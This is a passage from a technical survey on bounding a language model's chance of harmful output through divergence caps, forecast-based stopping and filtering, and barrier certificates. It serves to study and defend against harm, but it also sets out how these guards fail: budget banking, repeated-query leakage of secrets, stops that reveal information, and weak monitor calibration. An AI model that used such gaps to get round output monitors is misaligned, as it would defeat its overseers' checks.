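This is the chain rule for KL divergence. If $D_t\le k_t$ after every prefix, the total divergence is at most $K=\sum_t k_t$. For example, a cap of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens limits the total to 10 nats. The total is often lower, because $D_t$ may be below $k_t$ at some tokens.

A stricter method caps the largest log-ratio over all possible next tokens, instead of the average. If no token at step $t$ is more than $e^{k_t}$ times as probable as under the reference model, multiplying over the steps shows that no response is more than $e^{K}$ times as probable. The per-step caps therefore add up to $K$, as caps on the average do.

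### From a total to a probability of harm

With a worst-case cap, the conversion takes one line. Every harmful response is at most $e^K$ times as probable as under the reference, so summing over the harmful responses gives

$$P(H)\le e^{K}q .$$

For a KL cap, group all responses into harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence (this is the log-sum inequality), so $p=P(H)$ must satisfy

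$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \le\ K .$$

The ceiling is the largest $p$ that does, which a computer finds quickly. A cruder formula is enough for mental arithmetic:

$$P(H)\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)} .$$

The table uses a reference model that gives a harmful response 0.01% of the time.

| Total cap $K$ (nats) | Ceiling on $P(H)$, KL cap | Ceiling on $P(H)$, worst-case cap |
|---|---|---|
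| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.074% |
| 5 | 62% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The KL ceilings are so much higher because KL is an average of log-ratios over all responses. A model can give harmful responses 15.5% of the time, about 1,555 times as often as the reference, which is a log-ratio of 7.3 nats. Its harmless responses are slightly less likely than under the reference, with a log-ratio of −0.17, and the average over all its responses is 1 nat. A worst-case cap of 1 nat rules out this model because the log-ratio of its harmful responses is above 1.

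Both ceilings on $P(H)$ reach 100% when $K=\ln(1/q)$, which is 9.2 nats here. A cap of 0.01 nats a token allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so neither ceiling limits $P(H)$ at that length. To guarantee that $P(H)$ stays below 1% over 1,000 tokens, a designer would need a KL cap of about 0.00004 nats a token or a worst-case cap of 0.0046 nats a token.

### The four-digit code again

Suppose the reference draws digits uniformly, so it produces the secret code 7309 with probability $q=0.01\%$, and the other model is the one that memorised the code. A KL cap of 0.5 nats per digit limits the probability of each correct digit to 49.5%, up from 10% under the reference. At that limit, the code leaks in $0.495^4$, or about 6%, of responses, compared with 66% without the cap.

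The 2-nat total gives a ceiling of 28%, nearly five times the true probability of a leak. Part of the gap arises because the model stops diverging once it writes a wrong digit, so its expected total is only 0.93 nats, which lowers the ceiling to 14.6%. The rest arises because the total doesn't reflect how the divergence is spread across digits. To leak the code 14.6% of the time with an expected total of 0.93 nats, a model would have to write 9 almost every time it reached 730. That takes about 2.3 nats at a single digit, far above the cap of 0.5.

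Bounding each token's probability separately and multiplying the bounds is therefore better when only one particular string is harmful. When many different responses are harmful, the bound has to come from the total departure across all tokens.

A worst-case cap of 0.5 nats per digit limits the probability of each correct digit to 16.5% and the probability of a leak to 0.074%. The leak limit equals $e^2q$, so the bound from the total is exact here.

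### Near access-freeness

The idea of certifying a model by its distance from a safe one was developed for copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) starts from the legal requirement that a copier must have had access to the original. For each copyrighted work, the paper imagines a safe model trained without that work. A model is *$k$-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution diverges by at most $k$ bits from that of the corresponding safe model. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

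The criterion suits copying because $q$ is tiny. A model that has never encountered a long passage would reproduce it only by accident, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the passage's length, so even a large $k$ can be useful. In an image experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a training set, trained a model on it and rejected any output whose log-ratio exceeded 500 bits. This removed 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model copied either picture. The cap allows an output to be up to $2^{501}$ times as likely as under the safe model, but they estimate that the safe model's chance of producing a given image exactly is around $2^{-7680}$. The bound covers only exact reproduction, and near-copies are more likely.

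They define the criterion for both kinds of divergence and warn that KL needs an extra condition. If the log-ratio of a response is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its mean, except with probability $\delta$, then

$$P(H)\le e^{(1+\varepsilon)K}q+\delta .$$

The condition matters for the model that gives harmful responses 15.5% of the time. Its log-ratio is far from the mean on exactly those responses, so $\delta$ is at least 15.5%.

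Their basic method for building such a model is to split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to 1. A work that only one model has memorised gets almost no probability. The drawback is that rescaling raises these probabilities, by a larger factor the less the two models agree.

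Applying this method token by token to two small language models gave an average worst-case log-ratio equal to 7% of the average uncertainty (entropy) about the next token. If every token were like the average, the chance of copying a passage would shrink exponentially with its length. Vyas and colleagues say this will not strictly hold. The ratio is likely to be far above average in memorised passages.

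### How Anchored Decoding enforces a cap

He and colleagues apply near access-freeness to existing models. The software runs the openly licensed reference alongside a strong model that may have memorised protected books. At each token it looks for the distribution closest to the strong model's that stays within the cap:

$$\min_{p}\ D(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{strong}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le k_t .$$

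Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier and setting the derivative to zero makes $\ln p$ a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities, plus a constant. The solution is therefore a weighted geometric mean:

$$p(v)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{strong}}(v)^{\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the strong model is already within the cap, $\beta=1$ and the software uses it unchanged. If the cap is zero, $\beta=0$ and the software uses the reference. Otherwise it searches numerically for the $\beta$ at which the divergence equals $k_t$. In the toy example, a $\beta$ just under one half turns the reference's 10% and the strong model's 90% into 49.5%.

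The software computes this after applying the temperature and other sampling settings, so the cap applies to the distribution it samples from. The paper's main theorem uses the chain rule to show that the whole response then stays within $K=\sum_t k_t$. Solving each step separately does not always give the best distribution for a given total, but searching over complete responses would be infeasible.

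A constant cap wastes budget at tokens where the models agree. Anchored Decoding therefore banks what it does not spend, much like the running cost budgets discussed earlier. Number the tokens from zero, let $k$ be the nominal allowance per token, and let $a_i$ be the divergence spent at token $i$. The cap at token $t$ is

$$k_t=\max\Big(0,\ (t+1)k-\sum_{i<t}a_i-\delta_0\Big).$$

With $k=1.5$, $\delta_0=0$ and 0.1 nats used at each of the first three tokens, the fourth token may use up to $6-0.3=5.7$ nats. The running total never exceeds the budget accrued so far, so a response of up to $T$ tokens stays within $kT$ nats.

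The term $\delta_0$ is the *prefix debt*, which tightens the limit when the strong model seems to have memorized the prompt. The software compares each prompt token's log-probability under the two models and sets $\delta_0$ to the average of the five largest positive differences. If that average is 6 nats and $k=1.5$, the first four tokens come entirely from the reference. He and colleagues added the debt because they found that copying mostly starts early in a continuation. The debt affects when the output can depart from the reference more than it affects the overall guarantee, since 6 nats of debt would lower a 300-nat total only to 294.

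### What the copying tests found

He et al. paired two reference models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, with three strong models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout). They had the models continue passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the results with the real text using six measures of overlap. The "copying gap" is the difference between the strong model's overlap and the reference model's.

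The paper reports that the method closes up to 75% of this gap while keeping most of the strong model's quality, but its detailed results list settings that close at least 75% for all six pairs. At those settings, web searches supported 48% to 56% of the claims in generated biographies, and a language model rated the fluency of the novel continuations between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5. The small reference model paired with Llama 3.1 70B scored 53% and 4.0, compared with 9% and 3.0 for the reference model alone and 44% and 3.8 for the best rival method.

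For that pair, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the strong model alone, because the reference model is much smaller. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, they need a version of the method that works byte by byte. In a speed test with Llama 3.1 70B, this version took 1.5 times as long and needed 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, compared with 0.14 seconds for the strong model alone.

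The theorem accounts for little of these measured reductions in overlap. A typical setting, $k=1.5$ with responses of up to 200 tokens, allows a total KL divergence of 300 nats. If the reference gives each successive token of a protected passage a probability of 5%, or about 3 nats a token, its probability $q$ of copying all 200 tokens is about $e^{-600}$. The KL total then limits the constrained model's probability of copying them to about 50%. For a passage of 100 tokens or fewer, the total sets no limit below 100%.

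Multiplying the token probabilities, as for the four-digit code, gives a much better bound. With 1.5 nats available, each copied token can have a probability of at most 70%, so the chance of copying all 200 is at most about $10^{-31}$. Banking preserves this bound for a passage that fills the whole response, because spreading the budget evenly maximizes the chance of copying it.

Banking weakens the protection for passages that start later. If the two models agree for the first 100 tokens, the software banks 150 nats. It can then copy the next 100 tokens with certainty, even if each uses 3 nats, because another 1.5 nats accrue at every step. With a constant cap of 1.5 nats, the chance of copying those 100 tokens would be below $10^{-15}$. Banking gave a better trade-off between copying and quality in the tests, but it means that "1.5 nats per token" is not a limit on each token.

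He and colleagues also built a version with worst-case caps. It scales the strong model's token probabilities by a common factor and caps each at $e^{k_t}$ times the reference model's probability. For the same reduction in copying, it wrote more fluently than the KL version, but its biographies were less accurate. With the same 300-nat total, its upper bound on the probability of the 200-token passage is $e^{-300}$ instead of 50%, which is a strong reason to prefer it for someone who needs a guarantee.

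### Beyond verbatim copying

He and colleagues suggest using the same method for privacy, code safety and policy compliance, but they tested it only on copying. In a small experiment on looser forms of copying, the method reduced the reuse of characters from well-known novels.

A leaked secret is the closest case to copying. A developer can train a reference model without the secret, and $q$ is then the chance of guessing it. But secrets are short, and a random password of 16 letters and digits corresponds to only about 66 nats. A total limit of 300 nats therefore guarantees nothing, and the model could accumulate enough unused allowance to print the password over 44 tokens of text on which the two models agree. Even with the smallest allowance in the tests, 0.1 nats per token or 20 nats in total, the KL bound permits a leak probability of up to 31%. If the 20 nats instead limited the worst-case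 total, a leak would be practically impossible.

Giving instructions for a weapon is much less like copying, because a huge number of different texts would be just as harmful. The probability of any one of these texts shrinks as it gets longer, but their combined probability doesn't have to shrink. A longer response may be more likely to be harmful, because it has room for more detail.

It is also unclear which model could serve as the reference. A model trained to refuse is one candidate, but its $q$ is not tiny on every prompt. In the jailbreak tests by Kapoor and colleagues, even the most resistant model had an average probability of harm of 14.4%. With that $q$, the ceiling on the probability of harm is 58% for a KL total of 0.5 nats and 24% for a worst-case total of 0.5 nats.

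Another candidate for the reference is a model trained on data without the dangerous material, as in the copyright case. This works only if the model cannot infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. The reference also lacks knowledge of related legitimate subjects, so the cap limits the strong model on those subjects too. He and colleagues observed this with biographies. As they loosened the cap, accuracy recovered quickly for famous people and slowly for obscure ones, because knowing a rare fact and having memorised a novel both make the strong model diverge from the reference.

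No choice of safe model helps when the harmful text is in the prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a protected text and asks the model to print it. The safe model also prints it, so $q$ is close to 1 and the criterion still holds. They consider this reasonable for copyright, since a word processor is not to blame for what people paste into it. That reasoning doesn't work for a company that wants its model to refuse to translate or tidy up a user's bomb recipe.

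### Criticism and replies

Cohen (2025) makes the most detailed criticism in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proving that near access-free models can still copy verbatim. One proof concerns the method that trains two models on separate halves of the data. Suppose the training procedure also stores every work in a lookup table, indexed by a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. A user enters the description of a book in the first half. The first model outputs the book with certainty, while the second generates something generic and gives the book a probability of, say, $10^{-50}$. The smaller of the two probabilities is $10^{-50}$ for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the book every time.

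This is consistent with the original theorem, because that method's $k$ varies with the prompt. In the example, $k$ is about 115 nats, and Cohen points out that the guarantee is meaningless for such a prompt. A fixed cap well below 115 nats would rule the example out. Anchored Decoding fixes its cap for all prompts, but a total of 300 nats is too loose to rule it out.

The other proof applies even when $k$ is fixed and very small. Cohen constructs a model whose reference model answers with fair coin flips. When a user asks about a position in the training data, the constructed model returns the correct bit slightly more than half the time (53.6% for a cap of 0.1 bits). A user who asks about each position often enough and takes the majority answer can reconstruct the entire training set with probability above 99%.

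The same attack works on the four-digit code. With a worst-case cap of 0.1 nats per digit, the model can produce the correct digit 11.1% of the time and each of the others 9.9% of the time. Any single response then has at most a 0.015% chance of containing the code. But a user who can start the response from any prefix can identify all four digits with a probability above 99% by drawing 20,000 samples for each digit, even if no response contains the full code.

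This is because, by the chain rule, divergence adds up over responses just as it does over tokens, so a cap on each response only loosely limits the total over 80,000 responses. A provider could set one budget for everything a user asks, but a total of 2 nats would leave an average of only 0.000025 nats per response.

Cohen built these models to leak, and accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. There is also some experimental evidence against near access-freeness. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked a protected image generator by querying it repeatedly and keeping the output closest to a target picture. Cohen reports that, compared with a single query, this raised their success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% with the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially optimised prompts. Cohen finds the single-query rates more worrying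 than the effect of repetition, because effective protection would have kept those rates negligible. However, the experiment is not a clean test of the theory, because the attacked system always kept a fixed share of its outputs, those with the lowest log-ratios, whereas the original method rejects any output whose log-ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

Other critics object to the legal reasoning. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source. Cohen agrees, and concludes that any protection the criterion gives comes from making similar outputs unlikely. The objection also applies to other harms, because a dangerous response is just as dangerous if the reference model might have written it too.

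Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that such criteria are too strict about material that anyone may use, and too lenient when a work's protected text also appears in many other works. If a novel is quoted all over the web, removing the novel itself from the training data does not produce a safe model. Cohen objects that nobody wants to reduce copyright law to a formula, but accepts the point about repeated text. Dangerous information that appears in many documents would cause the same problem.

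Cohen proposes an alternative that covers everything a user does with a model, including repeated queries. It relies on *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any single document can change the resulting model. Suppose a user would copy with probability at most $\beta$ when working with a model that had never had access to the work in question. If the data contain at most one item derived from any protected work, the user's chance of copying any work with the real model is at most

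$$(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\,\beta+N\delta ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure the strength of the privacy and $N$ is the number of protected works behind the data. The factor $N$ makes this demanding. With $\varepsilon=5$, $\delta=0$ and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million, which does not match the formula.) Nobody can check a user's $\beta$, not even the user. Cohen considers it feasible, though expensive, to assemble tens of thousands of suitable documents, enough to fine-tune an existing model, but hopeless to do so for the data needed to train a large model from scratch.

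## Limiting the forecast chance of a harmful ending

A cap on departure from a reference model limits $P(H)$ only if the reference rarely produces harmful responses. A forecast limit targets $P(H)$ directly. After each token, the software estimates the chance that the finished response will be harmful. If that chance is too high, it stops the response or changes the odds of the next token. With exact forecasts, this can bring the probability of a harmful response to zero. In practice, a network has to estimate the forecasts, and some of the guarantees no longer hold when its estimates are wrong.

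### Why an exact forecast has no drift

Let $M_t$ be the forecast risk when the model itself, at its present sampling settings, writes the rest of the response:

$$M_t=P(H\mid x,y_{\le t}).$$

Before the first token, $M_0$ is simply $P(H)$. After the last token the response is either harmful or not, so $M_T$ is 1 or 0. In between, each forecast is the average of the possible forecasts one token later:

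$$M_{t-1}=\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,P(H\mid x,y_{<t},v)=E\big[M_t\mid x,y_{<t}\big].$$

This is the law of total probability. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a *martingale*. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) uses the same fact for random processes in general, and *Just on Time* (2026) uses it for diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order.

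In the toy example, each correct digit multiplies the uniform model's forecast by ten, from 0.01% at the start to 100% at the end. But each correct digit has a one-in-ten chance, and any other digit sends the forecast to zero, so the average forecast stays the same.

This gives an easy test of any claimed forecaster. The model writes many complete responses, with none stopped early, and the tester averages the forecaster's outputs at each position. Every average should equal the share of responses that turn out harmful. If the average is 2% at token 10 and 8% at token 300, the outputs cannot be forecasts at both positions. A score that rates only the text so far fails the test because it starts near zero and rises as harm appears.

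### How often a threshold interrupts

Suppose the software stops the response at the first prefix where $M_t\ge\tau$. Let $\nu$ be the position where it stops, or $T$ if it never does. Freezing a martingale when it first crosses a threshold leaves its mean unchanged, so $E[M_\nu]=M_0$. In the stopped responses $M_\nu$ is at least $\tau$, and in the others it is at least zero. Therefore

$$M_0=E[M_\nu]\ \ge\ \tau\,P(\text{stop}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{stop})\le\frac{M_0}{\tau}.$$

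This is *Ville's inequality*. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the same proof for any non-negative supermartingale, including one that runs forever. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for the forecast at one fixed position, but Ville's inequality covers every position at once, so checking the forecast after each token does not weaken the bound.

With $\tau=1\%$, the bound for the uniform model is $0.01\%/1\%=1\%$. The forecast reaches 1% at the prefix 73, and exactly 1% of responses begin with 73, so the bound is tight. With $\tau=0.5\%$, the software stops at the same prefix, but the bound rises to 2%. It is loose because the forecast jumps from 0.1% to 1%, overshooting the threshold.

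### What a lower threshold buys

With exact forecasts, every harmful response has a forecast of 100% by its last token. Any threshold up to 100% therefore catches all of them, as long as the software checks each token before the user sees it. A single check on the finished response would also catch them all. A lower threshold can't catch more, but it stops dangerous responses earlier, when less of the text is on the screen. It also stops more harmless responses.

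A response stopped at forecast $M_\nu$ would have become harmful with probability $M_\nu$. For the uniform model:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Prefix that triggers the stop | Responses stopped | Share of these that would have been harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7309 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 5% | 730 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 73 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 10% | 0.1% |

All the harmful responses are among those stopped, so the harmless ones that the software stops make up at most $M_0/\tau-M_0$ of the total. Dividing by the overall share of harmless responses gives

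$$P(\text{stop}\mid\text{harmless})\ \le\ \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{M_0}{1-M_0}.$$

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) derive this bound differently in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They show that the odds of harm, $M_t/(1-M_t)$, form a martingale among harmless responses, and then apply Ville's inequality to them. For traffic with many prompts, they average the starting odds over the prompts that led to harmless responses. Because this average weights each prompt by how often its responses are harmless, it simplifies to the same formula with $M_0$ replaced by the average $P(H)$ over the traffic. If 16% of responses are harmful, a threshold of 50% interrupts at most 19% of the harmless ones. At a threshold of 10%, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

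In practice, forecasting seems to catch unsafe responses somewhat earlier. Kavumba and colleagues tested their forecaster, StreamGuard, on 813 unsafe responses in which the first unsafe sentence was marked. It triggered by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of them and never triggered in 4.9%. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is meant to detect when text has already become unsafe, the figures were 89.9% and 7.9%. Both had a false-alarm rate of about 4.5% on harmless responses worded much like harmful ones.

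Stopping a response can also reveal information. In the toy example, a 1% threshold stops every response that begins with 73 right after those digits and stops no others, so a user who sees this happen a few times learns half the code.

### Decoders that change the odds

Instead of stopping, the software can continue the response with different token probabilities. $M_t$ is then a forecast for a model that is no longer choosing the tokens, so its expected change need not be zero. Let $\pi'$ be the new decoder, and suppose that at every prefix it can reach,

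$$E_{\pi'}\big[M_t\mid x,y_{<t}\big]\ \le\ M_{t-1}+\delta_t .$$

Averaging over the prefixes and adding up the steps gives

$$P_{\pi'}(H)=E_{\pi'}[M_T]\ \le\ M_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t .$$

The equality holds because whether a finished response is harmful does not depend on which decoder wrote it. If $M_0$ is 0.1% and the expected forecast rises by at most 0.001 percentage points per token, $P(H)$ is at most 1.1% after 1,000 tokens and 10.1% after 10,000.

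Suppose a new decoder raises the probability of each correct digit in the toy example from 10% to 11%. The largest expected rises in the forecast chance at the four positions are 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Adding them to the original 0.01% gives a bound of about 1.12%, but the true probability is $0.11^4$, or about 0.015%. The bound is loose because it counts the largest rise at each position in full, even though the decoder rarely reaches the prefix 730. If we weight each rise by the probability that the new decoder reaches its prefix, adding the rises to the original 0.01% gives the exact probability.

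Safety decoders are designed to keep $\delta_t$ at or below zero. *Value-filtered decoding*, by Einbinder and colleagues, removes every next token with a forecast above $\tau$ and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Removing the highest values from a distribution can't raise its mean, so the expected forecast never rises and $P(H)$ stays at or below $M_0$. The rescaled distribution is the closest to the original in KL divergence of all those that exclude the removed tokens. The divergence is $\ln(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the total original probability of the kept tokens. Banning the 0 after 73 gives a divergence of about 0.105 nats.

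Their theorem bounds the filtered decoder's own forecast by $\tau$ at every prefix it reaches. If the forecasts are exact and $\tau$ is below 100%, the decoder never finishes a harmful response, because the last token takes the forecast to 0 or 1 and the filter removes every token that takes it to 1. If $M_0\le\tau$ also holds, the decoder always has an allowed next token. The current forecast is an average of the forecasts after each possible next token, so when it is at most $\tau$, at least one of those forecasts must be too.

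In tests, the rate of harmful responses stayed well above zero. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network on the language model's internal activations to estimate the forecast. On three public prompt sets, filtering raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. The filter was strict, with target rates that allowed it to alter 45%, 85% and 65% of the responses that would have been harmless anyway. Some of the remaining harm comes from errors in the estimates. Some may come from the sampling, because the software draws a limited number of candidate tokens and uses the best one if they all fail. The judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so these figures exclude any harm it missed.

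*Controlled decoding* multiplies each token's probability by $e^{-\lambda M}$, where $M$ is the forecast after that token, and rescales. This also lowers the expected forecast, but every token remains possible. For the uniform model, $\lambda=5$ cuts the probability of printing the code by a factor of about 220. Forecast errors matter more here than with the filter because they change the weight of every token. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if each forecast can be off by up to $\eta$, the probability of any set of next tokens can shift by up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$, which is 24 percentage points for $\lambda=5$ and $\eta=0.1$. An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, so the filter is more robust when few tokens have forecasts near $\tau$.

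### A function that works without being a forecast

The proof of the additive bound uses very little about $M_t$. Let $B$ be any non-negative function of the prefix, with two properties. It is at least 1 on every harmful finished response, and its expected value rises by at most $\delta_t$ at each step from any prefix the decoder can reach. Then $\mathbf 1\{H\}\le B_T$, and so

$$P(H)\ \le\ E[B_T]\ \le\ B_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t .$$

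$B$ can be inaccurate partway through the response and still give a valid bound. For example, a monitor might have only the last two digits of the code, 09. It sets $B$ to 1% until the third digit appears, then to 10% if that digit is 0 and to zero otherwise. At the end, $B$ is 1 if the last two digits are 09 and zero otherwise. For the uniform model, the expected value of $B$ never rises, so $P(H)\le1\%$. This bound is correct, but it is 100 times the true probability. After the digits 12, $B$ is still 1% even though the response can no longer be harmful.

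The errors can only go one way, however. Starting the same proof at a later prefix gives

$$M_t\ \le\ B_t+\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\delta_s .$$

If $B$ is below the true forecast at some prefix, the allowances for the remaining tokens must make up the difference. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves a similar result for control systems, where the certificate plus its allowances stays above the exact probability of danger, which dynamic programming computes backwards from the end.

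Several other token-level limits fit this form. If harm is permanent, let $B$ be 0 while the text is harmless and 1 once it becomes harmful. The expected rise in $B$ at each token is then the per-token hazard, and the bound is the sum of the hazard limits. Nested CVaR of yes-or-no harm can also serve as $B$, with $\delta_t=0$.

Testing the step condition on a sample of prefixes gives little information about the rest, but software can enforce the condition during generation. The software computes $B$ for every candidate token and shifts probability away from tokens with high $B$ until the expected rise in $B$ is within the allowance. If no choice of tokens meets the allowance, it returns a fixed refusal with a $B$ of zero. The step condition then holds at every prefix the system reaches, even if $B$ is a poor forecast. Computing $B$ for tens of thousands of candidates would be slow, so in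 practice a top-K rule would first have to shorten the list.

As with cost budgets, the bound needs an extra term for harm that $B$ does not recognise:

$$P(H)\ \le\ B_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t+P(H\text{ and }B_T<1),$$

and the last term has to come from tests on complete responses.

### Step-by-step certificates in control theory

Engineers who verify robots and vehicles call a function like $B$ a *barrier certificate*. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), the stochastic version began with Ville's inequality and a function whose expected value never rises. This version bounds the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe region.

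Such functions can be hard to find, so later work let the expected value rise by up to a constant $c$ at each step, but the resulting guarantee covers only a finite time. Engineers call these functions *c-martingales*, and *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) credits the approach to Kushner (1967) and Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012). *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) shows that the probability of reaching the unsafe region within $T_d$ steps is at most $\gamma+cT_d$, where $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the function's starting value. This is the additive bound with the same allowance $c$ at every token. Like the hazard bound, it counts harm that later text withdraws. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) lets the allowance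 depend on the current state and reports tighter bounds in its examples.

Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, derive a product form. Suppose the expected next value of $B$ is at most $(1-\beta)B+\psi$, with $\psi\le\beta$. The probability of leaving the safe region within $T$ steps is then at most

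$$1-(1-B_0)(1-\psi)^T .$$

For $B_0=0.1\%$, $\psi=0.001\%$ and 1,000 steps, this gives 1.09%, barely below the additive 1.1%. They also note that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the system is certain to leave the safe region eventually. A language model that gives every token a nonzero probability is in a similar position. Removing tokens, as value filtering does, is like limiting the size of the disturbances.

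All these bounds grow with the number of steps. The researchers whose warning about accumulating short-term risks came up earlier avoid this by placing the condition on the long-term probability itself. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, work in continuous time. A version for tokens lets the forecast rise quickly while it is low and less and less as it approaches a limit $\tau$:

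$$E_{\pi'}\big[M_t\mid x,y_{<t}\big]\ \le\ M_{t-1}+a\,(\tau-M_{t-1}),\qquad 0<a\le1 .$$

Averaging over prefixes, the gap between $\tau$ and the mean forecast shrinks by a factor of at most $1-a$ per token, so

$$P_{\pi'}(H)\ \le\ \tau-(1-a)^T(\tau-M_0)\ \le\ \tau .$$

With $\tau=1\%$, $M_0=0.1\%$ and $a=0.1\%$, the ceiling is 0.67% after 1,000 tokens and just under 1% after 10,000. With a fixed allowance of 0.001% per token, the ceiling would be 10.1% after 10,000 tokens.

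Einbinder and colleagues prove the case $a=1$, in which the expected next forecast must be at most $\tau$ after every reachable prefix. Their proof needs this condition only at the last token, where the forecast becomes the outcome and the condition directly limits the chance of a harmful outcome to at most $\tau$.

Once the forecast exceeds $\tau$, the condition requires the next token to lower it on average. For text, this can be impossible, because no next token can lower the forecast if the response already contains a leaked password. A decoder with even a small chance of leaking the password early therefore violates the condition, and these small chances add up over the response just as hazards do.

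### What ProbGuard forecasts

ProbGuard, released by Huang and colleagues in August 2026, estimates the forecast risk from the first few tokens of a response. At each step, it uses the model's 50 most probable next tokens and their probabilities, as well as the token the model drew. It can therefore distinguish a prefix that nearly became a refusal from one with the same words that did not. Because ProbGuard does not need the model's internal activations, one guard can serve several models.

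Its training targets are the 16-sample estimates mentioned earlier, for which a judge model labelled the continuations. Huang and colleagues trained it on prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens and tested it on prefixes of 5 to 20.

The table gives two measures of forecast error for ten-token prefixes on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and target. The *calibration error* is the gap between the mean forecast and the mean target within a bin of forecasts, averaged over ten bins.

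| Model that wrote the prefix | Brier score, ProbGuard | Brier score, Qwen3Guard-Stream | Calibration error, ProbGuard | Calibration error, Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.028 | 0.180 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

ProbGuard is clearly the better forecaster, but Qwen3Guard-Stream was not built to forecast. It scores the text so far. If a prefix contains nothing unsafe but has a forecast risk of 60%, a correctly low score for that prefix counts as a large error in this comparison.

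Part of ProbGuard's measured error comes from the targets. For Qwen3-8B, Huang and colleagues compared the 16-sample targets with estimates from 128 samples and found a typical difference of 7.1 percentage points. The square of that difference is about 0.005, more than a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.014. The forecasts may therefore be closer to the true risks than to the targets.

In the early-stopping test, six jailbreak methods attacked Qwen3-8B, and each guard could intervene based on the first ten tokens. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time on one set of 100 harmful prompts and 37.8% on another. The rates fell to 0.8% and 0.7% with ProbGuard, and to 16.7% and 2.2% with Qwen3Guard-Stream. Llama-Guard3, the best of the other guards on average, had rates of 3.7% and 1.2%.

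These reductions are impressive, but a guard that stopped every response would score 0%. All the attack prompts were harmful, and the comparison does not show how many harmless responses each guard would stop at the same threshold.

Even with exact forecasts, a single early check would miss some harmful responses. Responses that pass a check at token ten have a forecast chance of harm below $\tau$, so fewer than a fraction $\tau$ of them become harmful. Catching the remaining harmful responses requires later checks, beyond the 20 tokens for which Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard.

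### How small a risk 16 samples can show

If all 16 continuations of a prefix are harmless, the target is zero, but at 95% confidence the true forecast could be as high as 17%. Showing that the forecast at one prefix is below 1% takes 299 harmless samples in a row, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Nazeri and colleagues face the same problem with whole responses. Ordinary sampling from a safety-trained model typically gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful response, so they steer generation towards harmful outputs to get a tighter bound.

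A network's forecasts can be somewhat more accurate than its individual targets, because it learns from many prefixes at once. If 1,000 similar prefixes each have a true forecast of 1%, about 160 of their 16,000 continuations will be harmful, and the network can learn the 1% average. But this works only if the prefixes share the same risk. If one of them is dangerous but looks like the rest, the network will give it a forecast close to the average.

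Averaging also doesn't remove the judge's errors. The judge that labelled ProbGuard's continuations flagged 5.8% of safe responses in a test on PKU-SafeRLHF. At that rate, a safe prefix has an average target of 5.8%, and there is a 62% chance that at least one of its 16 continuations gets a false label. A forecast of 6% could then mean no risk. The error rate on these continuations may be lower, since many are probably plain refusals that are easy to label.

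The two error measures would not reveal a failure at this scale. If every prefix has a true forecast of 1% and a forecaster always outputs zero, the forecaster's calibration error is 0.01, lower than the error in eight of ProbGuard's nine tests. Yet its output implies that $M_0=0$ and that no response will be harmful.

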